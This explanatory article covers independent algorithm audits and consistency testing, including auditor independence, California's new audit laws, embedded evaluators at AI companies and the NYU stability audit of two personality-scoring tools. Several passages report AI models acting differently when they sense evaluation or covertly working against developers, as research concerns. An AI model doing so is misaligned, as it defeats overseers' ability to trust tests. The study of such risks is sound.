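# How Independent Algorithm Auditors Test AI Systems for Consistency

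## What algorithm auditors do and what they mean by consistency

An algorithm audit is an independent assessment of an algorithmic system against stated criteria, carried out to hold someone accountable. The system might be a formula that scores loan applications, a program that ranks résumés or a large language model that answers questions from the public. The organisation responsible for the system is the auditee, and the rules, claims or thresholds that the auditor applies are the audit criteria. Auditors look for many kinds of fault, including inconsistency, which occurs when outputs that should agree do not.

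Suppose a woman applies for a job through a website that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 65. She uploads her résumé as a PDF and gets 71. A week later she applies for an identical opening at the same firm, pastes the same text into a box and gets 58. Her qualifications did not change, so whether she got an interview depended on either the file format or chance. This example is invented, but auditors have tested commercial personality-scoring tools for this kind of difference.

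Auditors care about consistency because of that unfairness, and also because consistency tests can expose a fault even when nobody knows the correct answer. The two scores are enough to show that 71 and 58 cannot both be right, whereas an auditor could show that 71 is too high only by knowing how well the applicant would do the job, which usually nobody knows. Many consistency tests also need only black-box access, which means that the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see inside the system.

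### What counts as an audit

Most definitions of an audit agree on the main points but differ in the details. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with standards set in advance. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a looser definition from a book by the Marquand House Collective, which also allows a system to be evaluated against claims or expectations about it. This matters for consistency because few laws state how often a résumé scorer may contradict itself, but a vendor may well have advertised "objective" or "repeatable" scores, and an auditor can hold the vendor to that claim.

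Developers also test their own systems, often with the same techniques auditors use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for these activities. Evaluation measures or characterises a system's properties, and verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. An assessment does either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party examines the evidence to assure others that the information is accurate or that the system meets its standards. A developer who sends one prompt to a model a hundred times and counts the different answers has therefore carried out an evaluation. The same runs can form part of an audit when someone independent does them, against stated criteria, for people who will rely on the result. Diakopoulos makes much the same distinction and would call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance".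 The distinction matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a developer's safety staff face pressure to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early when a launch date is near.

Certification is a formal statement that a system, process or person meets a standard. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but there must also be an agreed standard to certify against. Most algorithms had no such standard when four British regulators surveyed the field in *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which they work together. The regulators concluded that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can give advice but not assurance.

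An impact assessment identifies how a system could affect people if an organisation used it. The DRCF recommends impact assessments for risks that are not easily tested, such as the behaviour of algorithms that adapt to one another once they are in use. It also uses "audit" as an umbrella term that includes impact assessments, so not everyone separates the two. An impact assessment can identify the harm that an inconsistent system would do by giving one applicant two different scores, but a test is needed to show that the system does this.

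### Internal, cooperative and fully external audits

Audits also differ in the auditor's relationship to the auditee. An internal auditor works for the auditee but is separate from the team that built the system. Internal auditors usually have all the access they need, but the public usually doesn't learn what they find. In a rare case that became public, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

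In a cooperative audit, the organisation being audited hires or invites an outsider and grants some access under agreed terms. Christo Wilson and colleagues conducted this kind of audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and examined its code. A fully external audit needs no agreement. The news organisation ProPublica had none when it analysed the scores that American courts used to predict reoffending. It found that the scores falsely flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants.

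The term "third-party audit" is used for both of these last two arrangements, and people disagree about whether it should be. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a field scan of the occupation, reserves the term for auditors with no contractual tie to the auditee and calls hired outsiders "second-party". By that usage, pymetrics was wrong to market its audit as third-party, since it had paid for the work and several of its employees co-authored the study. Many researchers complained in an open letter. But Brundage and colleagues apply "third-party" to auditors who work inside a company under contract, with deep access to confidential material. The wider sense, in which a third-party auditor is one who neither works for the auditee nor helped to build the system, is now common and probably more practical. Because it covers both paid and unpaid auditors, readers of an audit also need to know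 whether the auditee paid for it.

### What else auditors check

Besides consistency, auditors examine such things as accuracy, bias, security, privacy, documentation and the auditee's internal controls. The DRCF sorts audits by depth. A governance audit reviews policies and paperwork, an empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs, and a technical audit examines the data, code and method. Most consistency tests are empirical, and the regulators say that empirical audits can establish that a problem exists but generally cannot explain it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, lists "robustness audits" beside security and privacy audits, and this term is perhaps the closest to an established name for part of consistency testing.

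### Who does the work

*Who Audits the Auditors?* is still the fullest account of the occupation, and it describes the field as it was in 2022. The researchers catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that carried out audits or did closely related work, received 152 answers to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found people at large technology companies, specialist consultancies, accountancy firms and civil liberties groups, as well as investigative journalists, academics and a few regulators.

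Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an audit: 12 as insiders, 16 as contractors and 11 as outsiders with no contract (respondents could choose more than one role, or none). The figures about practice therefore come from a small group, most of it American or European. About 77% of them assessed accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, 59% looked at security, privacy and consent, and about half examined the company's engineering process. Fewer than 40% tested how well a system withstands adversarial use, which is closely related to testing for consistency.

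Only 7% of respondents followed a standardised framework with a standard set of tools. That is probably about three people, since the neighbouring questions drew between 43 and 46 answers. The rest had built their own methods, often for one kind of case. When asked about regulation of audits, 75% found it absent or barely present, 24% wanted it stronger, and 1% called the present position "sufficient". The evidence on professional standards comes from the interviews, in which an internal audit lead at a social media company told the researchers that "there are literally no standards".

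The occupation has grown since then, although the best counts are of "AI assurance", which includes advice, training and software tools as well as audits. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms supplied assurance in the United Kingdom and employed 12,572 people to do it. Of these firms, 84 were specialised assurance companies, compared with 17 in a government study from 2023. The figures are a poor guide to the number of independent auditors, because the largest group, 225 firms, consisted of AI developers, and another 33 were companies that used AI and did assurance in-house. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market and had trouble finding staff who knew machine learning as well as law and governance.

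*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) finds that traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and venture capital also shape the make-up of the field, and expects their routines to influence how audits are done. Those routines may not be enough. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, goes further. Chiodo told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because any role without a counterpart on the audit team will not be audited.

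In the published literature, several roles usually share the work of auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI built into larger systems, found shared oversight in 65.5% of its documents. Developers appeared in 46.6% of the documents, auditors and domain experts in 44.8% each, and end-users in 39.7%, so more than half included no one with the title of auditor. Auditing may yet become a recognised profession. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that a British consortium chaired by BCS, the institute for IT professionals, is working towards this, and Belsky's *California creates independent AI auditors* (2026) reports that California is moving to create independent oversight of AI in workplaces.

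### Five questions about consistency

Consistency is agreement between outputs that ought to agree. A chatbot can reasonably write two different poems on request, but it should not give two different answers about the dose of a medicine. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which outputs should match and why, and an auditor has to do this before testing anything. Five questions cover most of what the auditor needs to decide.

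1. Does the same input give the same output? The auditor sends identical inputs repeatedly and counts how many decisions change. That share is the flip rate, and the flip rate when nothing at all has changed is the noise baseline. Every other test leans on it. If 4% of decisions flip between identical runs, a flip rate of 5% after a change of file format is weak evidence against the format.

2. Do irrelevant changes leave the result alone? Here the auditor makes a deliberate change to the input, known as a perturbation, and looks for a change in the output. The PDF and the pasted text belong here. What counts as irrelevant is a judgement that the audit criteria have to support: an applicant's postcode should not affect a résumé score, but it may properly affect a quotation for home insurance.

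3. Do answers fit each other and the stated rules? A system can repeat itself perfectly and still prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A. Or the employer may publish a rule that every applicant needs two years' experience while the system passes people who have one.

4. Does behaviour hold across versions, users and test conditions? Developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, as the DRCF observes, and earlier measurements need not survive the retraining. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The user can matter too. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same and varied only the identity that the model believed it was dealing with. As Krywko relates, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously, after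 longer and more critical reasoning. Auditors have reason to worry about that result, since a model may take them for just such people.

5. Would another auditor reach the same result? This turns the test on the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues want procedures that are reproducible wherever feasible, so that auditors apply them alike from one job to the next. The 7% figure suggests how far the field had to go in 2022, and Krywko still found no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026.

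### Reliability and validity

A system could do well on all five questions and still be wrong. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it, from validity, which is whether the system measures or decides what its owner says it does.

If a bathroom scale adds 3 kg to every reading, a man who weighs 70 kg sees 73 every morning, and his wife also sees 73 when she checks the reading. The scale is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Each reading is X = T + b + e, where T is the true weight, b is a fixed offset (here 3 kg) and e is an error that varies between weighings. Subtracting one reading from another cancels both T and b, leaving e₁ − e₂. Repeated weighings can therefore show how large the varying error is, but no number of them can reveal b.

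A second scale might have no offset but read 66, 74, 71 and 69 on four mornings. The average is exactly right, but a single reading can be off by as much as 4, and a job applicant typically gets only one score. Unreliability also limits validity. In the standard model, where errors are random and unrelated to anything else, a score whose repeat runs correlate at 0.64 across applicants cannot correlate with later job performance at more than 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity. The first scale shows that it is not sufficient, and a résumé scorer that gave every applicant 50 would show this even more clearly.

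How much a fixed offset matters depends on the use. A scale that reads three kilograms too high still ranks people correctly by weight, but the error matters if a lift has a strict limit. To find the offset, an auditor needs an object of known weight. The equivalent for a résumé scorer is a record of how all the applicants later performed, but no such record exists for those the employer turned away.

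## Who may carry out an audit, against what criteria and with what access

Suppose the vendor of the résumé scorer agrees to an audit after a run of complaints. Before testing begins, the vendor and the auditor have to settle who will do the work, what will count as a fault, what the auditor may see and which parts of the system to leave out. These decisions can determine the result. For example, the auditor needs version records to tell whether the vendor replaced the model during the test, and a threshold to judge whether a flip rate of 4% is a failure.

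### Independence and California's two laws

The usual worry about independence is that the auditee often pays, which gives an auditor who hopes for more work a reason to be lenient. Under California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether an applicant is free of the assessed company's control. It has until 1 January 2028 to write the detailed criteria.

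The rule on fees prohibits a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop a vendor from declining to rehire an auditor who reports a high flip rate.

California's SB 813 does not require any developer to be audited, whereas Illinois requires annual third-party audits of major frontier developers, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models. SB 813 instead gives developers a modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

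AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements and give the auditee a signed statement that the audit followed the law. They may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

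SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A journalist who checks a résumé scorer against its advertising does not meet that definition.

The legislature loosened AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rules before passing it. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version forbids seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only during the audit. It also bans auditing where a financial, business, employment or other relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence. This general ban covers ties that the drafts' 12-month rule missed, such as owning shares in the auditee, but it is harder to check than a date because someone has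 to judge what is reasonable. An engineer might now audit a former employer three months after leaving, and an auditor can start discussing a job with the auditee days after signing a favourable report.

### The White House accord

Three weeks after California acted, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight: a company's internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire their external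 auditors by the end of 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise even if one's assessments were much less rigorous than the other's. Desai's firm would gain from stricter definitions, but the objection seems sound given OpenAI's first arrangements.

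*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and that it presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord. One of them, Apollo Research, will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and will publish two reports. Another, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That work may well be useful, but a reader who learns only that OpenAI has hired outside evaluators cannot tell which kind of arrangement is meant.

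### Outside evaluators at desks inside the company

OpenAI's programme followed a proposal from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its competitor Anthropic. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he proposed that every frontier company give a team of third-party evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

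The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that the plan was "extremely naive". Auditors who have a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks become friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo also says that auditors most need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. These two points conflict, since the conversations that make an audit informative can also start friendships. Rotating the team might help, but new auditors would then have to learn how the company works every few months.

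Both critics also distrust redaction. Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo says anyone who starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects commercial and political considerations to decide what is removed.

Anthropic addressed part of this in later announcements. In October it gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and set out its requirements for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). For example, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, though this rule doesn't cover friendships. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company would have no veto over the team's conclusions,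 while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that it could still require redactions. Both reports are correct, and the first results show how these terms work together.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of two assessments METR published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

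In the second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

An awkward conclusion was published despite the right to redact, so that right does not make an audit useless, which was Chiodo's fear. But redaction does make the conclusion harder to check. A second auditor who sees only the published text cannot work through the evidence to find out whether they would reach the same conclusion, and consistency testing is partly meant to show whether auditors would agree.

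In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and objects to the choice of evaluator. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports a related complaint about some evaluators' closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk.

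Gyges's point about authority seems harder to answer. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. In an undated post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Only a law could give evaluators authority that the company cannot take away, and Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation.

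OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot for six people, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviors such as deception. OpenAI's protocol in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, while California dropped its own 12-month cool-off period.

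### What the qualifications certify

An independent auditor may still be incompetent, and none of the credentials on offer covers everything that a consistency test demands.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to govern its use of AI. A certifier accredited to this standard has shown that it is impartial and has staff competent to do that job. Its certificate covers the management system, not the output of any particular model. The résumé vendor could hold a valid certificate while its product gives the same applicant 71 and then 58, provided that the company has proper procedures for handling faults.

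ISACA, an association for people who audit information technology, offers individuals a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification and pass an exam on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques. Passing shows that a person knows the subject, but not that they have ever designed a repeat-run experiment or could separate a real effect of file format from noise.

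An accountancy licence certifies knowledge of accounting, auditing and professional ethics, but not skill with machine learning. It also puts the holder under a board that can discipline misconduct. California's AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants, on certain conditions, from some of its reporting and independence requirements. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, the accountancy board investigates. The arrangement is reasonable for independence, where accountants have long experience, but it does nothing to ensure technical skill.

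SB 813 comes closer to testing technical skill because applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. The agency can then examine these instead of inferring competence from a certificate. The professions are also starting to combine their skills. Desai describes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

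The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a registry of auditors is premature while there are no agreed standards for audits. The premise is largely true. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. (It and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on building up this kind of evaluation over five years, which would make an auditee one of the field's largest backers.)

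But most of what AB 1405 requires does not depend on technical standards. A state can forbid auditors from negotiating for a job with the company being audited, or give the public somewhere to report misconduct, without knowing the right flip rate for a résumé scorer. The timetable also helps, since SB 813's criteria are due a year before registration becomes compulsory, though they will apply only to designated organisations and not to everyone on the register. The Chamber's argument is therefore strongest as a warning that customers could easily mistake a registration number printed on every advertisement for a mark of quality.

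### Writing criteria that a system can fail

The criteria determine what the auditor can conclude, so they need to be specific enough for a system to fail them. Even New York City's law on hiring tools requires auditors to compare selection rates between groups, not results from repeat runs, so an audit would probably have to test the résumé scorer's consistency against the vendor's own claims.

Suppose the résumé vendor advertises "repeatable" scores. An auditor cannot test that word until someone turns it into a measurement, for example:

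*When the system scores the same file twice within 24 hours, with no change of version, the interview decision at a cut-off of 65 differs for no more than 1% of applicants.*

Each part of this sentence settles a possible dispute. The 24 hours and the fixed version separate random variation from deliberate updates. The sentence refers to decisions because a two-point change is harmless to an applicant who scored 90 but can deny an interview to one who scored 66. "Applicants" means the test files should resemble those that real people send. The 1% is a judgement about how much unfairness to tolerate. If 10,000 people apply, it permits 100 of them to get a different decision on a second run, and the employer or a regulator might want fewer.

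The auditor should also fix the threshold before running the test. If the auditor sees a flip rate of 3% and then sets the threshold at 5%, the system could not have failed. The vendor should not set the threshold alone, since it will tend to choose one it knows it can meet.

Claims about frontier models are harder to turn into criteria. Mowshowitz quotes four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research will assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute this, but no search of the records could fully prove it, because the searchers might have missed an attempt. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. To test that, an auditor has to specify who or what does the detecting and how often it may fail, since a monitor that catches 60% of attempts can detect subversion but still leaves a large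 risk.

### Matching access to the question

How much access auditors need depends on the question they are trying to answer, though they often ask for as much as they can get. The table shows how four kinds of access relate to the five questions about consistency.

| Question | Black-box queries | Logs and documents | Staff interviews | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same input give the same output? | Measure the flip rate directly | Show repeats that occurred in real use | May reveal stored answers or random settings | Can locate the source of the variation |
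| Do irrelevant changes leave the result alone? | Measure the effect of each change | Show which variations real users send | Explain how the system prepares each kind of input | Can show where the processing of two inputs diverges |
| Do answers fit each other and the stated rules? | Expose contradictions between answers | Supply the rules to test against | Bring out unwritten rules and manual overrides | May show whether a stated reason affected the result |
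| Does behaviour hold across versions, users and test conditions? | Detect a change but seldom its cause | Give the date of each new version or setting | Point to changes that nobody recorded | Allow direct comparison of saved versions |
| Would another auditor reach the same result? | Repeatable while the version stays available | Repeatable if the records survive | Hard to repeat | Repeatable if the developer saves the model and grants access again |

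Black-box queries can reveal a lot, but they can mislead even on the simplest question. If the vendor's software stores every score and returns the stored one whenever the same file arrives again, an auditor who uploads 200 résumés twice will find a flip rate of zero. Yet the first score for each may have been largely chance, and an applicant who adds one space to the file would get a new, possibly different score. An engineer could explain this in two minutes. More black-box tests could also reveal it, but only if the auditor thought to check for stored scores.

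Logs and documents mainly help auditors explain changes over time. If scores fell by five points on 3 June, a release record can show whether the vendor installed a new version that morning. Logs also record what the system did when nobody was testing it. Krywko's interviewees disagree about how useful this is. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being audited, while Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that sampling random interactions does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, since logs can correct a misleading test result but contain only situations that have already arisen. Auditors also need some assurance that the vendor has handed over all the logs.

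Auditors need to check what staff tell them, and may not be free to publish it. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless the company formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect the company from a careless remark by one engineer, but they also let it keep an accurate remark out of the report if no other evidence supports it.

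Access to internals includes access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and checkpoints (copies the developer saves during training). An auditor of the résumé scorer usually wouldn't need this much access, but the case for it is stronger with frontier models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version shortly before release come too late for problems that arise while the company is using a model internally. It also argues that these tests miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

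Apollo says final tests are also limited by models' awareness of being evaluated. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised who they were dealing with, but Steinhardt told Krywko that newer models no longer show this. An auditor who can read only outputs therefore has little way of knowing whether a model usually behaves as it does in the test. Access to the model's internals might help, although Steinhardt says the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

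### How much to take on trust

Auditors have to take some of what a company tells them on trust, however much access they have. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit relies on that trust. Higher levels involve deeper access, longer audits and a greater ability to check the company's claims.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with restricted access, which is close to the best outside testing that companies allowed when the paper appeared. Levels 2 and 3 add more confidential information and more scrutiny of how the company operates, so the auditor relies less on the company's statements. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend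 level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Levels 3 and 4 still need research.

For the résumé scorer, the level on the scale depends on how the auditor establishes that applicants get the same version as the one under test. At the lowest level, the auditor relies on the vendor's statement. A more demanding auditor would compare the vendor's release records with scores from live applications. At the top level, the auditor would need a check that still worked if the vendor had falsified the records. The same reported flip rate would deserve more confidence at each higher level.

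The levels measure how well an auditor can support a conclusion, not the quality of the criteria, so a level 4 audit can still test a trivial claim. Working on a company's premises does not guarantee a high level either. The six-week and four-month pilots at OpenAI cover material that outsiders have rarely seen, but they are still time-limited audits with agreed boundaries.

### What to leave out

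Every audit excludes something, and the auditor and auditee should agree on the exclusions in writing before they know the results. For the résumé scorer, they might exclude scanned documents, non-English applications, versions released after the test, and the recruiters who read the scores. Each exclusion can be a sensible way to limit costs. But if a fifth of applicants send scans, excluding scans may remove the worst inconsistencies from the test, possibly with the vendor's knowledge.

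Even generous access comes with such limits. In the first phase of its alignment work at OpenAI, METR will examine one training run, the company's largest of its kind to date. OpenAI chose the run, but METR may set its own priorities within it. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, and wants reports to state what the assessors excluded. An auditor needs the auditee's consent to disclose this too, because a confidentiality agreement can cover an audit's limits as well as its findings. Apollo Research considered the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly essential, and secured it from OpenAI before the work began.

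## Planning a consistency test, shown on two personality-scoring tools

The two inputs in a consistency test should differ in only one respect, so that the auditor can tell what caused any difference in the results. Preparing such inputs can be most of the work, as it was in an audit of two hiring tools.

Between November 2020 and September 2021, a team at New York University tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimated job applicants' personalities from their résumés and social media profiles. Rhea, Markey and colleagues reported the results in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (2022) and released software for similar audits. Their companion paper, *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022), divides the audit into four steps: describe the system and its use, identify the conditions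 that should not affect its output, build pairs of inputs, then query the system and compare the outputs.

The audit's method is still useful, but its results are five years old and do not describe either product as it is now. By November 2026 Humantic AI was selling profiles of potential buyers to sales teams. Crystal's *Personality API methodology* now claims about 85% accuracy for AI-only predictions, compared with the 80% Crystal advertised during the audit.

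### Describe the system and how people use it

The auditors first established what each tool took in, what it produced and how employers used the results. Both tools accepted résumés and LinkedIn profiles, and Humantic AI also accepted Twitter accounts. Both scored the four traits in a personality test called DiSC: Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness (which Humantic AI renamed Calculativeness). Humantic AI scored each trait from 0 to 10, while Crystal divided 100 points among the four. Humantic AI also scored the "Big Five" traits that many psychologists use, such as extraversion and openness. Tools like these are easy for an auditor to work with because the inputs are text that anyone can edit and the outputs are numbers.

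Employers could use the scores in several ways. One might interview everyone who matched an ideal profile by more than 90%. Another might rank the applicants by Steadiness and keep the top 25. If every score fell by five points, some applicants would lose interviews at the first employer, but the second would keep the same 25 people. The auditors therefore needed to measure both the level of the scores and their order.

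Neither vendor published its training data, its schedule for updating the model or much about how it had checked the model's accuracy. The publisher of DiSC stated that DiSC scores were "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

### Name what the vendor assumes will stay the same

The auditors took their criteria from the vendors' assumptions. This approach comes from *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022), which argues that an audit of a hiring tool should examine the ideas that justify the tool, as well as any bias between groups. For Humantic AI, the assumption identified was that personality is a good predictor of job fit, which rests on the idea that personality is stable over time.

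Rhea and colleagues asked what else would have to be true if the vendors' ideas were right, without accepting or disputing them. For example, if a tool lets an employer rank one applicant's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, the vendor is treating the two sources as interchangeable, so one person should get much the same score from either.

A facet is one condition that the auditor varies between two measurements while holding the rest fixed. The audit examined five:

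- the file format of the résumé, such as PDF or plain text;
- the source, meaning a résumé, a LinkedIn profile or a Twitter account;
- whether the résumé contained a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile;
- the date on which the tool scored an unchanged input, which the auditors call "algorithm-time";
- the date on which the applicant produced the input, which they call "participant-time".

It is especially useful to separate the date of the profile text from the date of scoring. If a woman's LinkedIn profile gets one score in January and another in September, either she edited the profile or the vendor changed the model. Scoring the January text again in September tests the model alone. To test her edits alone, an auditor would have to keep the January text and score it on the same day as the September text.

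A vendor can defend inconsistent scores more easily on some facets than on others. There is no obvious reason for a personality score to change when a résumé is saved as a PDF. A vendor could reasonably say that a résumé and a LinkedIn profile produce different scores because they contain different information, but then its product should not rank people scored from one against people scored from the other.

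### Build pairs that differ in one facet

The auditors recruited 94 graduate students in computing, engineering and data science, who got to see their own personality profiles in return. Of these, 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles, 89 supplied résumés and 32 supplied Twitter accounts. The auditors then made several versions of each résumé and matched them in pairs, which they call treatments. For the file-format test, they gave Crystal the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI did not take plain text, so they gave it a PDF and a Word document. For the link test, they gave Humantic AI the same PDF with and without a LinkedIn address at the top.

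Each student appears on both sides of a comparison, so differences between students cannot explain a change in the scores. If the auditors had instead sent PDFs from half the students and plain text from the other half, they would have needed many more students to distinguish the effect of the format from chance differences between the halves.

Access to both tools cost the auditors only about $3,000, not counting their own time. They paid $2,250 for nine months of Humantic AI and $753.82 for various Crystal subscriptions.

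### How a hidden link spoiled the first design

In the first runs, Humantic AI often gave a résumé and the applicant's LinkedIn profile identical scores if the résumé linked to the profile. The auditors suspected that the tool was using the linked profile instead of the résumé, and that it also stored which email address went with which profile.

To find out, they submitted a résumé with both a LinkedIn address and an email address, then a PDF that was blank except for the email address. They used their own accounts to protect the participants. Humantic AI gave both files the same personality scores. In these experiments it also displayed names, photographs and job histories that appeared on LinkedIn but not in the files.

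Some links were wrong. One participant had listed referees' contact details, and the tool attached a referee's email address to the participant's LinkedIn profile. The links also worked in both directions, so once the tool had made one, the auditors could change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a résumé that included the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". The website's opt-out form did not seem to work, since old scores stayed on the dashboard after the auditors filled it in.

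This spoiled the test design in two ways. The scores for a résumé and a LinkedIn profile could match only because the tool had read the LinkedIn profile both times. Scoring one version of a résumé might also change the score of the next version with the same email address.

From then on, the auditors removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and social media links from the résumés they sent to Humantic AI, and added back only the LinkedIn address for the link test. They found no such linking in Crystal, so they didn't change the résumés they sent to it. It was too late to repeat every earlier Humantic AI run, so some of the comparisons pair a profile scored in winter with a résumé scored in spring.

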